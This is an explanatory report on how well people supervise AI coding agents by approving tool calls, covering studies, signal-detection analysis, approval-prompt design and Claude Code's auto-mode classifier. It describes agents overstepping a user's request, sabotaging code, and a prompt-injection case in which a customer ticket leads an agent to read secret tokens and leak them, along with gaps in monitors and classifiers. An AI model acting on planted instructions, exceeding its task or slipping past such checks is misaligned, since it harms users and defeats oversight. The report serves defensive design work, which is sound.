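Supervising participants avoided these five designs 54% of the time on average. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so one person changes it by roughly nine points and only the larger differences deserve attention. Supervisors did well with consent boxes and poorly with sites that seemed to require an account, which several participants considered normal. These results apply only loosely to tool calls, because most web users have seen pre-ticked boxes before and nobody in the study faced a long run of requests.

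### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No independent team appears to have repeated Anthropic's test with developers who approve a coding agent's tool calls. The closest controlled study used people outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

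The 34 people who had to approve every action refused 142 of the 238 overreaching ones they saw, a catch rate of 60%. They approved 94% of the actions the task required, a false-positive rate of about 6%. Their answers varied widely by action, with 88% allowing an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm the flight and 21% allowing a public post that the user was travelling. The phone call was presumptuous at worst, so some of these approvals were not really mistakes. Excluding it raises the catch rate to 68%.

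Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. For another 44 participants, a model automatically approved eight of the harmless actions, leaving them with ten prompts, seven of them for overreaching actions. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among those who saw all 18 prompts. Removing harmless prompts did not make people stricter in this short session, but it might help in a working day with hundreds of prompts, which the study did not try to reproduce.

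A browser game offers a much larger and much less controlled set of decisions. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 choices from more than 40,000 rounds, in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Players also often blocked safe commands, such as the routine deletion of a build folder, which they denied 45% of the time. Just over a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

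Players of the game missed harmful commands more often when the commands looked routine. They missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35% of those that went outside the task's scope, for example by reading cloud credentials. They did worst with `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The game's history log, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside address, but 65% of players approved it. The miss rate across three disguised commands of this kind was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. Injected calls resemble these disguised commands more than obviously destructive ones, so a test built on clearly dangerous commands, as Anthropic's was, probably overestimates how well people would catch injected calls.

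Both catch rates, 60% and about 66%, are more than four times Anthropic's. In both settings, harmful actions made up at least a third of what people saw. The game's players knew they were looking for threats, and Yan's participants had just answered questions about whether an assistant should spend money, delete things or read private data. The testers in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary prompts and had no hint that one was coming. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause of the gap, but a working developer's situation is closer to that of the testers.

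In *Coding With "Enemy"*, which used longer and more realistic sessions, more than 100 participants worked with an agent for about five hours, and 94% failed to detect its sabotage. They were judging the agent's code, not its tool calls, and careful review of code may not carry over to tool calls. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that, of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. People have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness in self-reports like these, but the survey did not measure how often developers missed harmful actions.

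Research on individual approval decisions has only just begun. In October, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Let the Agent Do It?* that no study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests as they arise during development. They conducted 18 interviews and surveyed 115 practitioners about how they decide, but did not test whether they decide correctly. A November experiment, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), counted unsafe approvals to compare two ways of presenting an agent's actions, but its sample was too small to determine the difference in approval rates.

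## Why do people miss the one harmful action among many harmless ones?

### Warnings that people stop seeing

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, as when a person stops hearing a clock tick. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports this effect in people who viewed computer security warnings inside a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with later repetitions.

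If approval prompts have the same effect, a developer's attention should start to fall within the first few prompts and keep falling as more appear. The lower refusal rate after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test fits this. But the scans measured how much processing a warning received, not whether people then made bad decisions. Security warnings also tend to repeat word for word, while each approval prompt shows a new command in a familiar format. A developer could be used to the format and still notice an odd command.

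Field data from browsers suggest that people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome. For warnings about faulty encryption certificates, the shares were a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. The certificate warnings differed in design between the two browsers, which probably explains part of that gap. Certificate warnings also often appear on harmless sites, so users have good reason to distrust them. Approval prompts have this problem in an extreme form, because nearly every one concerns a harmless action.

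### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting for submarines noticed fewer of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank face every second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements.

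*Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press) describes an early monitoring experiment in which people's accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it. Later experiments found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many simple monitoring tasks. It was usually steeper when harmless events came faster, even if the share of events that mattered stayed the same. If the same holds for approval prompts, a developer who sees 60 prompts an hour will catch a smaller share of harmful calls than one who sees 20, and both will do better after a break.

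*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, gives a reason to doubt this prediction. It cites Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection does not decline when the signal stays visible. The skips in Mackworth's clock test were over in a second, but an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. The scrolling list of calls that a classifier has already allowed is closer to the clock test, because a harmful call moves off the screen whether or not anyone has read it. Vigilance research may therefore apply more to people watching an agent in auto mode than to people approving its calls.

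The decline in detection over time may also be weaker in complex work. A report from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, quotes an early critic who said that close simulations of radar and sonar search never produced the standard decline. A National Academies Press publication reports little or no decline over several hours in several experiments with 6 to 36 sources to monitor, although participants missed some signals throughout. A developer's catch rate for harmful actions could likewise be poor from the first approval prompt and stay poor.

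### An agent that is nearly always right

In automation research, complacency means checking a system less because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The system occasionally missed a fault, which participants were supposed to catch. People whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of these faults, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 80%. When watching the engine was the only task, participants detected faults well with either kind of system.

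For agents, this predicts that supervision gets worse as the agent gets better, and is worst when the developer is doing something else. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior from interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they checked a system's work at first and stopped once it had proved reliable. Another watched YouTube while Codex worked.

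The aircraft experiment differs from tool approval in two ways. Participants could ignore the engine gauges altogether, whereas a developer has to press a key to answer a prompt, which should help. But a missed engine fault showed on a gauge, so participants could have caught it by glancing at the right moment. The query for the token table has no such visible sign, so a developer may look at it and still allow it.

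### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether rarity alone makes people miss targets. Their observers searched images somewhat like baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Professionals also show this effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped breast-cancer cases into a clinic's normal workflow, and specialists missed 30% of them, according to the news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The specialists missed 12% of the same cases in a set of images where cancer was common.

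Harmful tool calls are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, and any particular kind of harmful call is rarer still. The closest data come from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of the difference may be because players had less practice at recognising the rarest items.

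Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
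|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The last two columns describe the same ten people. When tools were rarest, they corrected well over half of their misses without being told they were wrong, so in those cases they had seen the tool and pressed the "absent" key out of habit. A developer who has just pressed Enter forty times may make the same slip, but the agent may run the call before the developer can take it back.

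Corrections helped much less in later experiments with harder searches, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*. The query for the token table is like one of these harder searches, whereas a person who reads a command that erases a disk knows at once that something is wrong, as in the easy search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, an undo button would do little to help someone who was thinking about something else when the prompt appeared.

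Whether rarity has the same effect on approvals may depend on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), describes experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rarity made people reluctant to report a target only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead became readier to report the rare category. Approval prompts give no explicit feedback, but a developer who allows a call usually sees the work carry on without trouble, even after a silent theft. In effect, the developer gets feedback that every approval was correct, so developers seem more likely to become reluctant to flag harmful calls than too ready to flag them. No experiment with approval prompts has tested this.

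### The best possible reviewer also misses

Reviewers can miss a harmful action even when they are paying attention. Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones (sensitivity, or d′) and the reviewer's willingness to refuse. That willingness depends on the criterion, which is how much evidence of harm the reviewer needs before refusing.

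In the simplest version of the theory, each tool call gives the reviewer an impression of danger that can be placed on a scale. The impressions from harmless calls form a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Those from harmful calls form an identical curve, shifted towards greater danger by d′. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess. If d′ is 2, the average harmful call looks more alarming than about 98% of harmless ones, but the curves still overlap.

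The best criterion follows from the odds and the costs. Suppose an impression is *L* times as likely to come from a harmful call as from a harmless one, and *b* is the base rate. The odds that the call is harmful are then *L* × *b* / (1 − *b*). Refusing pays if these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false refusal. The reviewer should therefore refuse when *L* is greater than

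β = [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss].

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, then β is 999 × 1/100, or about 10. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only when the reviewer's impression would be at least ten times as likely if the action were harmful as if it were harmless. The threshold on the scale of impressions is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, which is 1 + 1.15 = 2.15 when d′ is 2. About 44% of harmful actions and 1.6% of harmless ones exceed this threshold.

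With that d′ and those costs, even the best possible reviewer misses 56% of harmful actions. In 100,000 actions, such a reviewer stops 44 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly refuses about 1,570 harmless ones, so more than 97% of the refusals are mistakes. If a false refusal costs one unit, the total cost is about 7,200 units, compared with 10,000 for approving everything. A stricter reviewer with the same ability could catch 84% of harmful actions, but only by refusing 16% of harmless ones. Under these assumptions, the total cost would be about 17,400 units, which is worse than approving everything.

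The result depends heavily on how harmful a miss is assumed to be relative to a false refusal. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, which is plausible for a stolen production key, the best policy is to catch 84%, despite all the interruptions. A miss also harms customers and employers, so a developer who weighs only personal inconvenience will choose a laxer criterion than the company would want.

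### How much of the measured failure is rational?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The table shows how the best possible reviewer would perform at different levels of sensitivity, with the same base rate and costs as the example. The last column divides that reviewer's miss rate by the testers' 86%.

| d′ | Best reviewer's catch rate | False-positive rate | Best reviewer's misses as a share of the testers' |
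|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.3% | More than all |
| 2 | 44% | 1.6% | About two-thirds |
| 3 | 77% | 1.2% | About a quarter |
| 4 | 92% | 0.5% | About a tenth |

The share of misses explained by a sensible unwillingness to refuse depends on how easily the testers could have recognised the danger. Outsiders cannot estimate the testers' d′ without their false-positive rate. Pooling all the answers in Yan's study of people who approved every action gives a d′ of about 1.8, but those people were judging whether an assistant had overstepped its instructions, which is often debatable. Anthropic says the danger in its commands was plain, so a d′ of 3 or more seems a fair guess for someone who read them. If that is right, a sensible unwillingness to refuse explains at most about a quarter of the misses.

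With a d′ of 3 and a base rate of one in 1,000, catching 13.6% of harmful actions is the best policy only if a false refusal is more than twice as bad as a miss. That may be true for the paid testers, so their behavior could have been rational, but it would be absurd for a developer with a production database.

The theory also assumes that the reviewer has looked at the call. If the testers stopped 92% of the dangerous commands they read, as the table's last row would imply, their overall catch rate of 13.6% means they read about 15% of the dangerous commands. Klein and Feltmate point out that when people stop looking for a while, they make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, a pattern that is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Anthropic's published figures aren't enough to separate these causes either.

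Not reading approval prompts can be a reasonable choice. At five seconds each, reading 1,000 prompts takes about 83 minutes, and at the assumed base rate one of those calls is harmful. If the developer has a 44% chance of recognising it, each catch takes about three hours of reading, plus the interruptions from refusing harmless calls by mistake. That time is well spent if it prevents the theft of customer data, but not if it only saves a scratch file. A developer who reads every prompt with equal care spends most of that time on calls that could do little damage.

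Even the fall in the testers' refusal rate during a session may not be due to fatigue. In many vigilance experiments, according to National Academies Press, observers' sensitivity held steady while their criterion for reporting a signal became stricter, perhaps because they were learning how rare signals were. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies in which observers at first reported more signals than there were, then reduced their reports towards the true rate. A tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has learned something true about the agent, but past commands are a poor guide to the next one because an attacker can choose when it comes.

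The row with a d′ of 1 is the most worrying for prompt injection. When harmful calls look nearly like ordinary ones, the best policy under these costs is to approve almost everything, and urging reviewers to be more careful would mostly produce more false refusals. Reviewers need better evidence to catch more harmful calls without refusing more harmless ones, so the content of the approval prompt matters as much as their diligence.

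### People who check and still miss

Inattention and rarity cannot explain all misses. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests did not detect. Participants had to pass the tests before submitting their work, but were told that passing did not guarantee correct code.

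Silent defects affected a third of the tasks, so they were not rare, and six tasks leave little time for fatigue to set in. Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, participants still resolved only 28 (39%). They seldom suspected a problem in the other 43, and after 34 of those failures (79%) they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required tests, for example by running the code on an input or asking the agent to review it. The problem was usually which check they chose. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

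Only 35 of the 71 cases produced output that could have exposed the defect. In five of those, the participant saw the output but did not realise what it meant. In another four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it, and in the remaining 26 the participant fixed it. Two other defects were resolved without a targeted test.

Approval prompts pose a similar difficulty. A developer may check that the query for the token table only reads data and comes from a familiar tool, but not compare it with what the agent was asked to do. The query passes both checks, which can make the developer more confident without making them more likely to catch a harmful action.

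Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Correcting a defect takes extra time, so this difference does not show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it. Still, the participants who found defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which is consistent with reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would succeed.

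Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share of silent defects people resolved, but skill in Python did. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern makes sense if the hard part is knowing what could be wrong. Someone who has used agents daily for a year may have had much more practice at accepting the agents' work than at finding faults in it.

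People seemed to be more careful for a short time after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This looks like complacency returning after a single success, but only six people were in the group with the intervening task. The paper's overall percentages also imply 14 successes across these 35 tasks, while the two counts add up to 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and a much larger study would be needed to establish how long such an effect lasts.

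After three tasks, participants in the experiment saw which of their solutions had failed. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 before. They did not check more often, but they chose better checks and more often understood what the checks showed. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without this feedback.

These figures can't be used as catch rates for approval prompts. The participants reviewed finished code, could run it as often as they liked and had minutes for each task, while a developer at a prompt often has a few seconds and one line of text. Success also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average. Still, the participants were confident in faulty work despite having extra time and tools that would normally help, which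 is a bad sign for decisions made under worse conditions.

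## What should an approval prompt show, and when should it appear?

To give reviewers better evidence, the designers of an approval prompt must decide what unit of work to submit for approval, what information to show next to the buttons, and how often to interrupt. A product can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### What does the person approve?

In most products, each approval prompt covers a single command or tool call. In the ticket example, the developer would decide on the query for the token table separately from the later write that sends the keys out, so each decision would cover only part of the theft.

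A file change is easier to judge. Claude Code shows proposed edits as a diff, a view of the lines added and removed. This works well for code, but a query that only reads data produces no diff.

With plan-level approval, the person approves the whole task once, before it starts. Wang and colleagues give two examples, a research design called ACE and the commercial coding agent Devin. If the agent writes its plan before reading any tickets, text in a ticket cannot have shaped the plan. Protection then depends on enforcement. Software that blocks calls outside the plan would stop the token query, but an agent that is only instructed to follow the plan can still follow a planted instruction later. A vague step such as "query the database for details" would also allow the theft, and even users who reject 39% of plans might approve it.

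The unit of approval that best fits the theft is a data flow, where the person decides whether information from one place may go to another. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems, several of which label data as private or public and restrict where it can go. Wang and colleagues found no product that let users label data this way. They suspect that people find it easier to judge whether an action is risky than whether a data source deserves trust.

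### How much do current products show?

Some of the products that Wang and colleagues reviewed showed little more than "Allow this action?", and Claude Code showed the raw command. Prompts for file edits and plan-level approvals showed the most information, in the form of diffs and plans, while the per-command prompts that make up most approvals showed the least. Wang and colleagues classified the products from public documents and didn't test whether people decide better with more information.

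Wang and colleagues also reported that no production system had adopted risk-adaptive prompting, in which the tool estimates each action's risk and interrupts only above some threshold. That finding depends on a narrow definition, because they also write that Codex approximates this pattern by prompting only at the sandbox boundary, and they list Cursor among the tools that prompt for high-risk actions. RTBAS, a research prototype, prevented every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss of usefulness.

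The new classifier defaults in Cursor and Claude Code have since made it out of date. However, these classifiers usually block a risky call instead of asking the person about it, so they don't quite match the design RTBAS proposed.

Michael and Roesner found a less visible version when they tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, and the browser console recorded the call as not requiring approval. Codex had an explicit switch for automated review, off by default, that covered every tool in the session. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission. An automated reviewer changes how often people see a prompt, but it doesn't by itself improve the prompts that remain.

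### Prompts in 290 accounts of file damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how approval fails in practice, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. User review was involved in 105 of the reports. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, including six that involved both. In the 25 that involved only uninformative prompts, users had not switched approval off, so better prompts might have helped.

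In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for both words. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have allowed similar edits to any file. Short commands can be just as opaque. Approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains, and the user can't see that from the command.

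The counts aren't failure rates, because people mostly report damage they have noticed. Only 21 of the reports involved prompt injection. An AI agent assigned the initial labels to most of the reports, although the researchers reviewed its output.

The filesystem YoloFS prompts users to approve effects instead of commands. For example, a user decides whether the agent may read a particular secret key, regardless of which command it uses. Changes to files stay in a holding area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, while Codex needed 0.4. A program answered all the prompts and chose "allow" whenever it could, so the test measured how often prompts interrupted the work, not the quality of decisions.

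In another 11 tasks, an ordinary-looking command had hidden destructive effects. After seeing which files had changed, the agent reversed the damage itself in eight tasks. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal and left them for a user to reject. Holding changes back wouldn't help with a stolen key, because nobody can reverse a disclosure. YoloFS also does not protect a remote database.

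### Asking about what a call completes

Consequence-oriented approval tells the person what a call would do when combined with earlier calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* illustrates the need for this with an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file name looks ordinary.

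The proposed interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, relies on a recorder that the agent cannot alter. The recorder stores each call with its actual arguments and effects. A tracker then notes which files came from which sources. If the agent writes a new file *z* after reading inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the file's recorded ancestry *L* includes the ancestry of every input:

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₖ)

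This rule can attribute a file to a source the agent copied nothing from, but it avoids silently losing track of sensitive data. Before a consequential action, a monitor compares the combined effect with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or, if the records are incomplete, unknown. The prompt shows the restriction verbatim, the exact call, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Reviewers can open the events behind that statement, but they don't see the monitor's verdict and have to judge for themselves.

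The researchers tested four interfaces on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per interface. Every participant made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful. The last column gives the sensitivity measure d′, calculated from the pooled answers.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
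| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| Arguments, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

Participants with more information refused more requests of both kinds, but the rise in d′ suggests that they also got better at telling the two kinds apart. With the base rate and costs from the earlier worked example, an increase in d′ from 1.3 to 1.8 would raise the best possible reviewer's catch rate from just over a tenth to about a third.

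The evidence for showing more information is stronger than the evidence for organising it by consequence. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When violations depended on several intermediate steps, participants wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests with each interface.

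Better prompts also take longer to read. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and these rates held, reviewers would spend about 10 hours reading for each harmful request they caught with the short description, 12 with the ledger and 16 with the log. They would catch more harmful requests with the ledger than with the short description, but fewer per hour of reading. The ledger therefore makes sense for a few calls that could do serious damage, not for every test command.

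The rates would probably be worse in practice, because harmful requests would be much rarer than in the study. Participants also saw only correct consequence statements. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It also raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless cases. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it normally detected 69 of 80, but only 60 when attacks were adapted to it and 51 when some records were missing. A missed violation could give a reviewer a falsely reassuring summary, and the researchers say the next study should test deliberately wrong summaries.

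The monitor can also act without a reviewer. When it blocked both violations and unknowns, two small open models carried out forbidden actions in 13 of 240 malicious runs, compared with 110 without the monitor. The number of harmless runs they completed fell from 214 to 206.

The design also needs the user to state a restriction that the monitor can check actions against. The invoice user had said "summary totals only", but a developer who asks for the latest tickets hasn't said what the agent must not read. The prompt could still quote the developer's request, but the token query wouldn't break any explicit rule.

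### How often should the tool ask?

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of confirmations as a problem of minimising the user's time. They watched eight people supervise agents and found that people commonly checked the result, searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the remaining steps.

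Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the tool will next ask at step *j*. In simplified notation, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C*ⱼ + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*ₘ × [*D*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *E*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C*ⱼ is the time to confirm the result at step *j*, and *P* is the probability that all steps since *i* are correct. *F*ₘ is the probability that the first error is at step *m*. In that case, *D*ₘ is the time to find the error, *R*ₘ the time to explain the correction, and *E*ₘ the time to redo steps *m* to *j*. *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end, assuming the best choice of later checks. The algorithm works backwards from the final step to find the schedule with the lowest total.

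Frequent checks save time only when mistakes are common, as a two-step task shows. Suppose that confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, and ignore the time for explaining corrections, which does not affect the best schedule. If each step is 90% reliable, checking only at the end takes an expected 1.9 units, compared with 2.7 for checking after each step. At 50% reliability, checking after each step is faster, at 8 units compared with 8.5.

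In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's schedule, tasks took 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but the extra checks added 4.5% when it came late. The experiment didn't include a fixed schedule, such as a check every four steps, so part of the benefit may come from having any intermediate checks.

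The model is poorly suited to planted instructions. It counts time and assumes that redoing a step repairs the damage, but redoing a step can't undo the leak of a key. It also calls for fewer confirmations as the agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes, even though one successful injection can do as much harm as before. Most seriously, it treats all earlier steps as correct once the user confirms the current result. The developer's list of tickets would look perfect after the token theft, so confirming it would mark the theft as correct too. The model also assumes that people always find an error when they look for one, but in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study they missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

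Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk in the costs and making checks mandatory for high-stakes actions. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. For the token query, what the call could expose matters more than how many steps have passed since the last check.

### Warnings that change or make people wait

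The brain-scan study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues also tested polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time. In two experiments, one in the scanner and one that tracked mouse movements, these warnings resisted habituation better than conventional ones. People can still habituate to them, however, and neither brain scans nor mouse movements measure whether people make better decisions. Changing the colour or layout of an approval prompt also doesn't alter the fact that "allow" is nearly always the right answer.

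A forced delay of a few seconds between pressing "allow" and running the call might help developers who press the wrong key out of habit. It would give them the kind of second chance that helped people in Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, at least when the target was easy to recognise. But developers may learn to look away until the delay ends, and then it would only slow them down.

Extra friction can even reduce protection. The study of file damage found that repeated requests to run commands outside a sandbox led users to disable the sandbox entirely. Delays and unusual designs are therefore best kept for the few calls that could cause serious harm. Wang and colleagues cite the precedent of browser security warnings, whose designers simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer harmless prompts were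 no stricter about harmful ones, so making prompts rarer may not be enough.

### One query, three prompts

The examples below apply these ideas to the query for the token table. They are illustrations, and their effect on real developers is unknown.

| Form | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Raw command | Run `SELECT * FROM integration_tokens` with `execute_sql`? |
| Request and effect | You asked for the latest support tickets. This query reads all six rows of `integration_tokens`, which your team marked as secret. It changes no data. Allow it? |
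| Source and consequence | You asked for the latest support tickets. The agent has since read ticket 4127, written by a customer. That ticket mentions `integration_tokens`, but your request does not. This query would give the agent six secret keys, and the agent can post messages that the customer can read. Allow it? |

A developer can infer from the raw command that the query only reads data and, if they recognize the table name, that it will return secrets. If the developer assumes the agent needs those secrets, nothing on the screen contradicts that.

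When the prompt shows the request and effect side by side, the developer can see the mismatch without knowing the database. The developer then has good reason to refuse, but can't tell an attack from an over-thorough agent and might let the session continue. This version also depends on someone having already marked the table as secret.

The source and consequence suggest that the customer's ticket may have prompted the query. A developer who sees this can refuse the call, stop the session and remove the ticket. But a simple text search will find no match if an attacker describes the table without naming it. The prompt should therefore present a match as a clue to the cause, not proof of it, and developers shouldn't take a missing match as a sign of safety.

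It may be best to ask five seconds later, when the agent tries to write the customer's message. The tool could then show that the message contains values from the token table, so the developer would be judging an actual disclosure instead of a possible one. Waiting is reasonable only if the tool can recognise the copied keys and the agent can't send them out another way in the meantime.

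## Can an automated check replace the person who approves?

Even a well-designed approval prompt works only if someone reads it. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier instead. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. How well it handles calls that look like ordinary work depends on which calls it checks and what information it has about them.

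### The path of a tool call

According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code checks each call in a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that decides the outcome. It starts with the user's own deny and allow rules, and with ask rules, which always bring up a prompt. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit any program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force.

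Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder then go ahead without a check, except for changes to certain protected files. Anthropic's engineers reasoned that checking routine edits would slow the work down and that developers can review them later through version control.

Most other calls go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, first gives a one-word verdict. If the filter allows the call, the call runs. If the filter blocks it, the model reasons through the same material step by step and can overturn the block. This second stage removes false alarms, but it can't catch anything the filter has let through.

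When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Approving the pending call switches auto mode back on. The classifier has just refused that call, which should be a strong warning to the user. But Anthropic's testers, who had no such warning, approved most of the commands that the classifier blocked.

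Under the block limits, a misdirected agent also gets more than one try. If each harmful call had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one call will usually block a similar one.

A separate scan on Anthropic's servers checks each tool result for attempts to redirect the agent before the result reaches it. If the scan finds one, it adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and keep to the user's request. The text still reaches the agent, so the scan helps only if the agent follows the warning. Neither of Anthropic's articles on auto mode gives a miss rate for the scan alone.

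### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's guidance file and the agent's tool calls, except for lookups such as file reads and searches. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of the tool calls.

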